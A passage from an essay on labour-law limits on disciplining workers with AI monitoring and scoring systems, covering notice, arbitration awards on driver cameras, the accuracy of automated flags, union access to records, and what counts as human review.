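Employers may object that vendors release updates constantly, sometimes without telling their customers. An employer can require the vendor to announce changes, and can run last month's data through each new version before using it for discipline. Without these checks, the vendor could change the standard workers are disciplined under without the employer knowing. If the test shows that 30 drivers who scored above 85 would now score below it, the company knows the rule has changed, and it can tell the drivers and give them a few weeks to adjust.

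### Does disclosure let workers game the system?

Employers have good reason to keep the details of a score private. Call-centre agents who learn that calls over eight minutes count against them may transfer difficult callers to a colleague. Warehouse workers who know how the system counts items may pick the small, light ones first. The score then rises while the work gets worse, and the employer loses whatever information the score used to give.

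Notice does not require an employer to reveal how it catches people. X's foreman could spot-check X's tags without announcing when. A bank can keep secret how it detects theft by tellers, because every teller already knows that theft is forbidden. Once it accuses a teller, though, it must disclose the evidence.

An employer can disclose a rule while keeping its detection method secret only if the two are separate. In a productivity or safety score they are often the same thing. "Hard braking" means whatever the sensor counts as hard braking, so an employer that hides the method also hides the rule. Workers can't adjust their conduct to a rule that nobody can state to them. Such a rule can't support progressive discipline either, because a warning is meant to let the worker correct the problem, and repeated warnings about an unexplained score penalize the worker without giving them a real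 chance to improve.

Disclosure also does less damage when the measure is good. If drivers brake more gently because they know that harsh braking lowers their score, the company gets what it wanted. If workers can raise the score without doing better work, the measure is poor, and it is doubtful that a penalty based on it reasonably relates to the performance the company can expect. Most measures are somewhere in between, so the employer loses something by disclosing them. It can keep a score undisclosed if it uses it only for planning, training or choosing what to examine more closely, but it should have to explain any score it wants to punish people for.

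### Notice to the union: the POLITICO case

Workers need notice so that they can adjust their conduct, and their union needs it earlier, while the employer can still change the system. US labour law already requires unionised employers to bargain over many changes to working conditions, and in a 1997 case involving Colgate-Palmolive the National Labor Relations Board held that these include installing hidden cameras. Employers often argue that a broad management-rights clause lets them make such changes without bargaining, so unions have begun to negotiate specific clauses on AI.

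The best-known test of such a clause involved the news publisher POLITICO. Its journalists and those of its sister publication E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, and ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract's AI article requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces new AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025). A separate provision requires that any use of AI to assist in newsgathering comply with POLITICO's ethical standards and "involve human oversight" (quoted in Techdirt, *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*).

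The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries, displayed prominently on POLITICO's homepage, generated running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025, let subscribers to the paid POLITICO Pro service generate 500-word policy reports from POLITICO's archive. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) gives examples of errors by both. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars. Report-Builder's output stated that *Roe v. Wade* was still law and included invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

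The Guild filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the hearing took place on 11 July 2025. The company did not defend the reports as good journalism. According to Roush's *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (2025), which draws on Nieman Lab's reporting on the transcript, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz accepted that the Report-Builder output he was shown did "not reflect reality". He argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom". The product and engineering teams had built it, and no editorial staff reviewed its output. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him as saying he would not publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

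With this defence, the company was relying on the absence of editorial review to argue that the contract's requirement of human oversight did not apply. The arbitrator ruled for the Guild on 26 November 2025. By the Guild's account, he found that the company had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either product, and had published both without human editing. He wrote that if the goal is speed at the cost of accuracy and accountability, "AI is the clear winner", but that on those two measures AI as POLITICO had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

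That last remark attracted attention, but it is the less durable part of the ruling because it concerns two products from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The duty to give notice does not depend on how good the tool is, so even if Report-Builder had been flawless, the employer would still have had to give 60 days' notice and bargain if it materially affected journalists' jobs.

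POLITICO's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, said in a statement that they respected the decision and would keep embracing new technology (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The two sides then spent months negotiating the remedy. In 2026, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that the company would close Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries.

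The case was about newsroom tools that did not score or penalise journalists, so the arbitrator did not have to rule on just cause. It does show that an arbitrator will enforce a notice clause on AI, and that this can end a tool's use. But the process is slow. More than a year passed between the first grievances and the award, and Report-Builder stayed available until the settlement. If it had been a disciplinary system, workers could have been penalised throughout that time.

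A union that copied POLITICO's notice clause might find that it doesn't cover monitoring software, because the clause applies to tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A company could argue that a camera in a delivery van doesn't change the driver's duties, since the route and parcels stay the same. A clause meant to cover discipline should name monitoring, scoring and evaluation, and should apply to major updates as well as new tools.

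### Bargaining over AI in 2026

The verb in a notice clause matters too. Poynter (2023) reported on an earlier contract at FT Specialist, a publisher of trade titles, where management wanted only to "discuss" the effects of new technology. The union insisted on "bargain", because a duty to bargain under US law requires the company to negotiate in good faith and consider concessions. A company that only has to discuss a scoring system can hear the union's objections and still introduce the system the next day.

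CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes a one-day walkout in April at the investigative newsroom ProPublica over AI and other issues. At the New York Times, management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including a requirement for human oversight, although its own editorial principles call for human guidance and review. Management did not want that promise in a contract because it wanted flexibility as the technology changed. ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, also thought it was "just too soon" to make commitments in a multi-year contract.

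That is a reasonable objection to clauses that ban or prescribe a particular tool, which could be outdated within a year. It is much weaker against notice and bargaining requirements, because a clause like POLITICO's commits the company to a procedure whatever the technology. The Times union also complained that staff were told to use AI "ethically" with little guidance on what that meant. If an employer disciplined someone for unethical use of AI, the vagueness of that instruction would be a good defence under the KVP principle that a rule must be clear.

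Unions at several McClatchy newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, are also testing older clauses. They filed grievances over a tool that repackages reporters' stories for different audiences, alleging that the company broke contract terms requiring advance notice of major technological changes.

Canadian public-sector unions have gone further and asked for limits on the use of AI in discipline. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes a bargaining guide from the Canadian Union of Public Employees. The guide recommends that employers not use AI in discipline or discharge at all, and that workers have a right to a full explanation of any decision an AI system makes about them. A complete ban may be hard to win and harder to define, since it could cover an attendance system that counts absences.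 The right to an explanation is closer to what arbitrators already expect of employers.

Another Ontario union, OPSEU, asked only that 57 hospitals notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. In August 2026 the interest arbitration board setting the terms of a new contract for 14,000 employees refused. The board thought the agreement's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI. If a hospital later brings in a scoring system without telling the union, OPSEU can quote that reasoning in its grievance.

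## Evidence produced by machines

A worker may know a reasonable rule and still deny breaking it. The employer must then prove the breach, because it made the accusation and usually holds the records. If the accusation began with an automated flag, the arbitrator must also decide how much weight to give the machine's report.

### How much proof the employer needs

Most arbitrators require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the charge is more likely true than not. If both sides' evidence is equally convincing, the employer loses. Many US arbitrators require a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, when the charge is theft, fraud or something else that could make it harder for the worker to find another job. That standard has no fixed number, though lawyers who try to give one often say about 75%. A few arbitrators have required proof beyond reasonable doubt where the alleged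 conduct was also a crime.

The main reason for the higher standard is that a dismissal for theft can shut someone out of an industry. Opponents reply that the contract mentions only just cause and that an arbitrator cannot send anyone to prison. In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that one standard, the balance of probabilities, applies in Canadian civil cases however serious the allegation. The evidence must still be clear, convincing and cogent, so the practical difference between the two countries may be small.

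If an employer accuses a driver of holding a phone, a flag from the camera is evidence in much the same way as a co-worker's report, except that the union can't question the camera. It could ask a co-worker where she was standing and whether she dislikes the driver.

### When an employer may film its drivers

The fullest arbitration ruling on AI monitoring so far concerns whether the employer may collect the evidence. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms binds private employers and protects workers' dignity, privacy and right to fair and reasonable working conditions. As in the Irving case, a union can challenge the system before the employer disciplines anyone.

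In 2023, Coach Canada, a bus company based in Montreal, fitted its whole fleet with a camera system from the vendor Samsara. Fasken's *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles* (2025) describes one camera that filmed the road and another that filmed the driver from head to knees until 15 minutes after the engine stopped. AI software checked for phone use, tailgating, missing seat belts and other safety breaches. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring*, when the software flagged an incident, it sent a clip of 2 to 10 seconds to Samsara staff, who forwarded it to management only if they confirmed the incident.

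The union objected to several functions, and the arbitrator, Francine Lamy, ruled on them separately on 28 August 2025.

| Function | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI detection of safety incidents, with short clips that vendor staff check before managers see them | Allowed |
| Live video from the camera facing the driver, for up to ten minutes a month per bus | Breached drivers' rights |
| Storage of in-cab footage unrelated to any incident, which designated managers could view at their discretion | Breached drivers' rights |
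| A photo of the driver on the vehicle-tracking page, refreshed every two minutes | Breached drivers' rights |
| Sharing incident clips within the company for training | Breached drivers' rights unless the driver consents or is completely unrecognisable |

Lamy accepted that the company needed to detect safety incidents, because it carries passengers in heavy vehicles under strict regulation. But the company could not show that the other functions helped prevent incidents. For example, it could not adequately explain why managers needed live video when the software already flagged unsafe driving. She gave the company 90 days to end these practices and awarded each affected driver $100.

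The automated part of the system survived, but the parts that let managers browse the footage did not. Software that reports only certain incidents can intrude less than a supervisor who may look in at any time. However, a driver who disputes a clip of a few seconds may need the footage from before and after it. An employer could lock away a longer stretch around each flagged incident and open it only if the driver contests the flag.

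### The DriveCam awards

Canadian unions had already challenged DriveCam, an older camera unit that saves 12 seconds of video when it senses a sudden movement such as hard braking. The vendor's staff screen the clips before the employer sees them. In *Syndicat des travailleurs et travailleuses de Sysco-Québec-CSN et Sysco Services alimentaires*, the arbitrator Beaulieu (2016) ordered the food distributor Sysco to remove the cameras from its Quebec trucks. The cameras kept drivers in view all day, even though managers saw only the saved clips. Sysco had no evidence of an accident problem among these drivers, and its statistics came mostly from the United States. Beaulieu thought the company could have tried more training, surprise checks or cameras that faced only the road.

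Straface's *Sysco Quebec ordered to remove driver-facing cameras* reports that the Quebec Superior Court left the order standing. Heather Devine, a transportation lawyer, told Straface that the drivers were being short-sighted, because people blame the trucker after a crash and in-cab video can show that the trucker was paying attention. The union's president gave this view some support in the arbitration, testifying that a clip had cleared a colleague by showing that he had lost consciousness.

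Arbitrators have allowed similar cameras in vehicles they considered dangerous. Roper Greyell's *Safety v. Privacy* (2019) describes a British Columbia award on Lafarge's concrete trucks, in which the arbitrator held that an employer need not show past accidents before it openly installs cameras. The system could not stream live video, and the company had given drivers 120 days without discipline to adjust. A Quebec arbitrator reached the same result for concrete mixers, and the Quebec Court of Appeal found that ruling reasonable in 2021, according to HR Insider's *Installing Camera in Truck to Analyze Accident Causes Is Valid Safety Measure*. The Ontario concrete company Innocon had a more specific reason for cameras, because collisions were damaging its provincial safety rating and threatening the business and the drivers' jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *Not everyone wants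 the latest tech*.

The awards disagree about whether the employer needs evidence of an actual problem, as Irving needed for its random alcohol tests, or whether it is enough that the vehicle could do great harm. Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2025), reviewed several of them when it investigated AI dashcams at Crane Supply, a wholesaler of pipes and valves. The company argued that its trucks carried flammable goods, but these were only occasional loads of adhesive in containers of at most four litres. The regulator still accepted the safety purpose, even for pickup trucks, because pickups are more likely than cars to kill other road users in a crash.

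Crane lost on a narrower point. Its system filmed continuously and kept the images for 14 days, and the company had not seriously considered one that records only around an incident. Crane said a proper investigation needed footage of everything that happened before and after. The regulator wanted evidence of this and got none, so it ordered the company to keep only a limited number of seconds of footage around each incident or stop filming inside the cabs.

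### Coaching clips and contract limits

Unions that do not challenge a camera system early may find it hard to do so later, when a member is in trouble. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process* describes a garbage-truck driver who had worked for Waste Management since 1997 with no discipline on his record. In January 2024 the camera recorded his truck failing to stop at a stop sign. The company used such clips for coaching, which it did not treat as discipline, but the driver refused to watch the video and called it "voyeurism". He refused again at later meetings and swore at managers, and the company dismissed him within two weeks.

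The arbitrator upheld the dismissal. He found the instruction to watch the video reasonable, and noted that the union had not challenged the cameras and that the driver had given no medical evidence of the anxiety he mentioned. Rosenberg, who was one of the company's lawyers, adds in *Safety First* that the driver showed no remorse even at the hearing.

The charge was insubordination, so the accuracy of the flags was not the main issue. But he had six in 30 days, and the arbitrator took them, together with his refusals, as a sign that he would not change if he returned. A flag that leads only to coaching can therefore help justify a later dismissal, so a union has good reason to record its objection to a wrong flag when it first appears, while the footage still exists.

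Some agreements restrict what the employer may do with its recordings. One at Autoliv, an Ontario car-parts manufacturer, barred the company from using cameras to monitor productivity or performance but let it use them for safety events, theft, property damage and misconduct. A lift-truck driver reported spilling a barrel and hitting a mirror. The company then watched the day's recording, saw what it considered far too long a break, and dismissed him for "time theft". The union called this a fishing expedition. In *Autoliv Canada Inc. and Unifor Local 1941*, arbitrator Crljenica (2026) admitted the video because the clause did not require the company to have a reason for watching the recording or to watch only the incidents it was investigating.

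The union presumably agreed to that clause when a manager had to spend time watching the video. AI software can run the same search on every worker every day, so the permission is now far more useful to the employer. A better clause would limit the search itself, for example to the minutes around a reported incident. The label "time theft" helped take the case out of the ban on monitoring productivity, but in the United States an accusation of theft may lead an arbitrator to demand clear and convincing evidence.

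Employers can also use evidence they broke the law to get. The brewer Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in an area where its workers took breaks, without the bargaining that the Colgate-Palmolive ruling required. The National Labor Relations Board still refused to undo the discipline of workers caught on camera. Quebec is stricter, because its Civil Code requires tribunals to reject evidence gathered in breach of fundamental rights if using it would discredit the justice system. Managers there who browse stored footage for misconduct may therefore be unable to use what they find.

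### Polygraphs, drug tests and video

Once the evidence is in, the arbitrator has to decide what it proves, which was also difficult with older machines such as the polygraph. Most arbitrators exclude polygraph results or give them very little weight. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating, and an examiner infers from these whether the person is lying. That inference can be wrong even when the readings are accurate. US law now forbids most private employers to use polygraphs except when investigating a specific theft or similar loss. Even then, the employer may not dismiss anyone on the result without other evidence.

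Like a polygraph, software that reports that a driver is drowsy or a call-centre agent sounds hostile infers a state of mind from physical signs, here eyelids or tone of voice. An arbitrator has good reason to treat the two alike. A report that a driver held a phone requires much less inference, and anyone can check it by looking at the clip.

Drug tests are much more accurate than polygraphs, but they may measure something other than what the employer needs to prove. Human Resources Director's *Arbitrator kills cannabis suspension* (2026) describes a signal maintainer at Toronto Terminals Railway who got out of his vehicle without putting it in park, climbed back in and hit the accelerator instead of the brake. A breath test and a saliva swab were negative, but a urine test found traces left after the body breaks down cannabis, and the company suspended him for 30 days without pay.

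The employee said he had smoked a little cannabis two or three days earlier. In February 2026 the arbitrator, Graham Clarke, cancelled all the discipline and awarded full compensation. The urine result showed that the employee had used cannabis, but the company had to prove he was impaired at work. The negative swab suggested he was not, as did the company's own form, which recorded his balance, eyes and awareness as normal. His nervousness after the crash did not prove impairment.

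A productivity score can fail as evidence for the same reason, since a jammed conveyor lowers it just as idleness does.

The rules for drug tests are also a good model of how to handle a machine's report. For US truck and bus drivers, federal rules require the laboratory to confirm a positive first test by a different chemical method. A doctor then asks the driver whether something such as a prescription could explain the result, and the driver can ask for a second laboratory to test another part of the sample. A written record shows who handled the sample. Employers seldom check a camera flag this carefully, although it can also get a driver fired.

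Arbitrators trust video more than either kind of test, because they can watch it themselves. The employer must first show that the recording is genuine and complete, which matters more now that software can produce convincing fakes. Mondaq's *Probative video evidence* notes that Quebec arbitrators tend to uphold union objections when an employer cannot prove this.

Even genuine video may not settle what happened. A Quebec bakery accused a worker of sabotage and went to court over the arbitrator's award. According to Canadian Lawyer, one issue was whether the surveillance video was direct or only circumstantial evidence of sabotage. Short clips also lack context. In the Sysco hearing, the company accepted that a driver shown in a clip at a traffic light had done nothing wrong, and argued only that a truck driver should always be careful.

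### What a flag proves

An arbitrator needs to know how often a detector's flags are right, which can be very different from the accuracy figure employers tend to ask for. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 drivers and 1% of them break its rule on phone use in a given month. The detector catches 95% of those drivers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag 950 drivers correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so only about a third of the flagged drivers would have broken the rule.

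- Correct flags: 95% of 1,000 drivers = 950
- False flags: 2% of 99,000 drivers = 1,980
- Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 1,980) = 32%

A flagged driver is about twice as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the flag alone does not meet even the preponderance standard. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 98% of drivers correctly, most of whom did nothing and were not flagged.

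This is a particular problem under Daugherty's reasonable-grounds approach, because a manager who has read "98% accurate" in a brochure will think he had good grounds. The US National Research Council gave the same warning about polygraphs in 2003. It imagined a test that would catch eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees, and calculated that nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common the conduct is. If 10% of the drivers broke the phone rule, 84% of the flags would be right, but if about 2% did, only half would be. Employers rarely know how many drivers break the rule. If a safety programme reduces violations, each flag becomes less reliable, even though the detector is the same.

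A high percentage may not satisfy an arbitrator either. The 84% applies equally to every flagged driver, so an arbitrator who accepted it as sufficient proof would knowingly uphold the dismissal of 16 innocent drivers in every hundred. Evidence about the particular driver, such as a clear picture of the phone, avoids this problem.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check, as accurate as the detector but with independent errors, examines all 2,930 flags. It would confirm 95% of the correct flags (about 900) and 2% of the false ones (about 40). Roughly 96% of the confirmed flags would then be correct, which is enough for either standard of proof.

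The calculation works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If a driver's hand hides what he is holding, the software may report a phone, and a person watching the same clip may make the same mistake, especially if told that the software reported one. The next table keeps the second check's success rate with guilty drivers at 95% and changes only the share of false flags it repeats.

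| False flags that the second check repeats | Confirmed flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 96% |
| 15% | 75% |
| 46% | 50% |
| 100% | 31% |

A reviewer who accepts almost half of the software's mistakes therefore adds too little to prove the charge. The phone company's records would be a much better check, because bad lighting in the cab does not affect them. So would an interview with the driver, who may have a receipt or a witness. Repeated flags against one driver are weaker proof than they seem, because the camera may be repeating the same mistake. If it mistakes his electric shaver for a phone, it will flag him every morning he shaves in the cab.

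Real error rates are hard to find, but the Sysco award gives a rough idea of how many clips a human check can remove. Even after the vendor's screening, the manager viewed about 50 clips a week and kept only 15% to 20% of them. The company said the rest were not serious enough to need training, so they were not all false alarms. But if the company had issued a warning for each clip, most of the warnings would have been for conduct that its own manager did not think worth discussing.

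Some contracts now require employers to check automated evidence before acting on it. In May 2026 Unifor (2026), a Canadian union, announced that school bus drivers in Toronto had ratified an agreement on the Samsara system. Under the agreement, the company cannot discipline drivers solely on the basis of automated alerts, risk scores or AI-generated ratings, and it must investigate and review the footage before it acts. The drivers belong to the same union local that lost the Waste Management case.

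The duty to review footage is the stronger half of that promise because it is harder to get around. A company could satisfy a "sole basis" clause by adding a supervisor's vague impression to the score. Even with a duty to review, though, the person who looks at the footage can still repeat the software's mistake.

### The union's right to the records

A union can find errors like these only if it sees the records behind the flag. US labour law requires employers to give unions the information they need to represent workers, and the Supreme Court applied this duty to grievances in *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967). A union saw machinery leaving a plant, suspected a breach of contract, and asked where the equipment was going and why, but the company refused to answer. The Court held that the union was entitled to information that was probably relevant and useful, without first proving its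 case to an arbitrator. The justices reasoned that unions would otherwise have to take every grievance to arbitration to learn whether it had merit.

For a disputed flag, relevant information would include the original footage, the software version and settings used that day, and any accuracy tests. The union should also ask how many flags of the same type managers rejected, since this is the best available clue to how often the system is wrong. The vendor may hold much of this. The Labor Board has required employers to make a reasonable effort to obtain relevant information from outside firms, so an employer can't just refer the union to Samsara.

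Canadian arbitrators can manage disclosure themselves. In *Hydro One Inc. and Power Workers' Union* (Stout, 2026), a dispute over driver-facing cameras at an electricity company, the arbitrator set a date for the union to request documents and gave the company one week to respond. He offered a conference call if the two sides disagreed about what to hand over.

### Confidential tests and trade secrets

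The main limit on an American union's right to information comes from *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). The company used psychological aptitude tests to choose instrument technicians for a power plant, and ten workers represented by the union failed to score high enough. The union filed a grievance and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and the scores. The company feared that the questions would leak and future applicants would learn the answers. It offered to give the materials to a psychologist chosen by the union and release individual scores if the workers consented.

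The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Labor Board had gone too far in ordering the company to give the tests directly to the union. The company had a legitimate interest in keeping the tests secret, and its offer on the scores was enough. The company could still face some scrutiny, because its offer of an independent psychologist remained open.

That arrangement would suit most software. Vendors mainly worry that rivals will copy their models, and an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement poses little risk of that. The expert could run the footage of the disputed incident through the same version of the software, try small changes in lighting or camera angle, and tell the arbitrator whether the result changes. Small unions may be unable to pay for this, so an employer that insists on secrecy should arguably pay.

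Employers also have reason to check the vendor's figures. Motive, a competitor of Samsara, had advertised its AI dashcam as several times better than Samsara's at detecting unsafe driving. Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case* reports that a commercial arbitrator found these claims "literally false". Samsara won $30.3 million and has called on Motive to let it make the ruling public. A trucking firm that bought the cameras because of those claims might have repeated them in good faith to a labour arbitrator.

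Houston's public school district relied on scores from a value-added model to dismiss teachers. The model estimates each teacher's effect on pupils' test results by comparing the pupils' actual progress with their predicted progress. A software company, SAS, ran the calculations and kept the method secret. The district did not audit the scores, and teachers could not recalculate them to find mistakes. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others, so the district did not promptly correct errors.

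The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let its claim under the constitutional right to due process go to trial. He rejected its other main claims, including one that the scores were too irrational for the district to use at all. He reasoned that if a public employer cannot give teachers a fair chance to challenge a secret score, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, not to force SAS to reveal its trade secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

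The constitutional right binds only public employers, but the burden of proof can have a similar effect under a union contract. If a private employer keeps its vendor's method secret, the arbitrator can give the score little weight or infer that the missing records would have hurt the employer's case. The employer must then prove the misconduct with other evidence.

### Complaints from people nobody can question

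Customer complaints come from people, but they raise the same problem as machine evidence because the worker cannot test them. Arbitrators usually admit them as hearsay, meaning statements by people who do not come to the hearing, but give them less weight than testimony. Many will not uphold a dismissal that depends on an anonymous complaint. Employers reply that customers won't testify over a rude remark and may fear an angry driver who knows where they live.

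Transit companies and casinos faced a version of this problem when they used "spotters", undercover agents who posed as customers and reported on staff. A Nevada statute forbids employers to discipline a worker for dishonesty or rule-breaking based on a spotter's report unless the worker, on request, gets a hearing and the chance to confront the spotter. This works for paid agents because the employer can order them to attend, but it would be unrealistic to require the same of every passenger who leaves a one-star rating.

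A partial solution is to give the worker the date, the trip and the full text of the complaint, but disclose the customer's name only to the arbitrator. The worker could then answer, for example, that the passenger had asked to ride without a child seat or that the restaurant had packed the wrong meal. App companies have raised free-speech objections to some disclosure rules of this kind.

An average rating hides even more, because it combines hundreds of judgments whose reasons nobody recorded. Many independent complaints about the same conduct support one another, and an arbitrator could reasonably act on them. But if a courier's low ratings all come from customers of one slow restaurant, a hundred of them are little better evidence against the courier than one, since the restaurant's delays may explain them all.

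## Investigation and human review before a penalty

Under most versions of just cause, an employer should investigate and hear the worker before choosing a penalty, even if its evidence already looks strong. This can seem unnecessary in a unionised workplace, because an arbitrator can later hear the whole case afresh and an innocent worker will have a chance to respond then.

A dismissed worker may wait a year without pay for an arbitration hearing, and most grievances never reach one. By the time of the hearing, the company may have deleted the relevant footage, and nobody may remember which scanner was broken the week of the incident. Managers also find it easier to drop a charge before a dismissal than to admit afterward that they fired someone by mistake.

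When an employer must act before it can investigate, Daugherty recommends in the notes to his seven questions that it suspend the worker during the investigation and pay the lost wages if the charge proves unfounded. The same approach would suit software, which could take a driver who seems drunk off the road at once and leave people to decide on dismissal.

### Weingarten and Loudermill

Two US Supreme Court rulings set minimum rights at this stage. In *NLRB v. J. Weingarten, Inc.* (1975), a co-worker had reported that Leura Collins, a clerk at a retail chain's lunch counter, took a large box of chicken and paid only a dollar. The store manager and a security specialist questioned her and refused her requests for a union representative. She explained that the counter had run out of small boxes, so she had put a dollar's worth of chicken in a large one. The specialist checked with the co-worker,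 who confirmed the shortage, and he told Collins that the matter was closed. Upset, she then said that all she had ever taken was free lunches, and the questioning started again.

The Court held that workers may insist on having a union representative at an interview that they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. According to the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Arbitrators View on Violations of Due Process*, the worker has to ask for a representative. The employer can then agree, end the interview, or let the worker choose to continue alone.

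This right is of limited use against automated penalties because it applies only if the employer holds an interview, and an employer that lets software issue the penalty may never hold one. The employer then also loses the information an interview would have produced. A camera over the lunch counter would have recorded Collins with a large box, as the co-worker saw, but the footage would not have shown why she used it.

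*Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) requires the employer to hear the worker before dismissal, but only in the public sector. James Loudermill, a school security guard, had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. About a year after hiring him, the board found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny in a routine records check and fired him for dishonesty without asking him about it. Loudermill said he had thought it was a misdemeanour. Under Ohio law the board needed cause to dismiss him, and he could appeal afterwards, but the appeal took about nine months.

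The Court held that the employer must tell the employee the charge, explain its evidence and let the employee respond before dismissing them, even if they can appeal later. This hearing can be brief and informal because its purpose is to catch mistakes before the full appeal. If keeping the employee at work in the meantime would be risky, the employer can suspend them with pay. Only public employees whose jobs have some legal protection, such as a requirement of cause, have this right.

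Software could now find Loudermill's conviction in seconds. The match would be correct, but it would not show whether he had lied or misunderstood his own record, and the charge of dishonesty depended on that.

### When the employer skips this step

Arbitrators mostly agree that an employer should hear from the worker before imposing a penalty, but they disagree about what to do when it has not. Some cancel the penalty whatever the worker did, and others reduce it. Many let it stand unless the omission harmed the worker's defence. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *YM Procedural Deficiencies* describes this last approach as letting the substance of the case determine the outcome.

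The Massachusetts Bar Association reports that many arbitrators order reinstatement and back pay when the employer did not provide due process, even if the worker committed the offence. It compares this to a court dropping charges because the police denied a suspect a lawyer. In one case, an arbitrator found no just cause after an employer confused the order of events, misdated witness statements and took no written statement from its key witness.

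This is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's failure to find any published award that was decided on a poor investigation alone. Daugherty's award in Grief Bros. looks like a counterexample, although the foreman there had not investigated at all. The disagreement is smaller if one distinguishes an incomplete investigation from a failure to hear the worker. Schwartz wrote in Labor Notes that few if any arbitrators would overturn a penalty because the employer had not interviewed every witness, but his own principles require the employer to hear the worker.

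In *Investigatory due process and arbitration*, the arbitrator Christine Ver Ploeg proposes asking whether the worker had a meaningful opportunity to tell their side of the story. An employer could pass this test with a short conversation and a few phone calls, but would fail if the worker learned of the accusation from the termination email.

Some arbitrators distrust procedural tests altogether. In *Working at the Margins of Just Cause*, Mittenthal and Vaughn object that arbitrators invented these requirements and that contracts typically don't contain them. Like Dunsford, they think Daugherty's questions suit the railways better, because arbitrators there only review the employer's record.

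That is a good argument for applying the questions to automated decisions outside union workplaces. The first investigation matters more when the later hearing is less complete, and a non-union worker or app driver who appeals may get, at most, a review of the company's file, much like the railway worker. If the file contains only what the software recorded, the reviewer will never see the worker's explanation.

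In union cases, judging the omission by whether it did any harm is reasonable if the employer has to prove that it did none. An employer that deletes its footage after 14 days and never speaks to the worker may have destroyed the evidence that would show the harm, and it should not benefit from that.

### Four practices called human review

Companies often say that a person reviews their automated decisions, but this can mean different things. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations, gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, though the employee had been to the dentist. The table shows how four kinds of review would handle that flag.

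| Kind of review | What happens | Result for the warehouse employee |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | A manager approves the software's output | The flag stands |
| Rerun | The system processes the same data again | The flag stands, because the clock-in time is the same |
| New investigation | Someone gathers further facts and asks the worker | The appointment comes to light, but the investigator may be unable to cancel the penalty |
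| Fresh decision | Someone decides whether to impose a penalty, with power to overrule the software | The penalty falls, if the decider knows about the appointment |

A manager who only signs off on a penalty has investigated nothing, so sign-off would fail any version of just cause that requires an investigation. Rerunning the software can catch a crashed program or a damaged file, but it repeats any mistake that comes from bad data or from the model itself. A different AI model may catch some of those mistakes, and may well be more reliable than a tired supervisor at spotting a phone in a blurred clip, but it would not have the driver's account of what happened.

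Just cause requires both a new investigation and a fresh decision. An investigator who learns about the worker's dentist appointment but must apply a fixed penalty anyway has not considered whether the penalty is fair. A manager who has full power to overrule the penalty but sees only the score has no reason to do so. The Dutch regulator takes a similar view of the law on automated decisions. A decision may still count as solely automated if its reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter. The regulator issued its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

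The same manager can usually investigate and decide, since most arbitrators reject Daugherty's demand for an investigator detached from the dispute. But a railway award in the files of SMART, a transport and sheet-metal workers' union, describes an officer who charged a worker named King, testified against him, dismissed him and then decided his first appeal. The award calls this a "flagrant abuse" of due process. A company that sends an appeal back to the team that approved the flag invites the same criticism, whether or not the final decider is neutral.

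### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known court test of human review is a set of three linked judgments that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued on 4 April 2023. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

One judgment concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by a Serbian law firm, explains that three of them received no details of what they had allegedly done. Uber argued that its software had only applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team had then made the decision. Its protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, the team was based in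 Kraków and, by Uber's account, investigated each signal manually.

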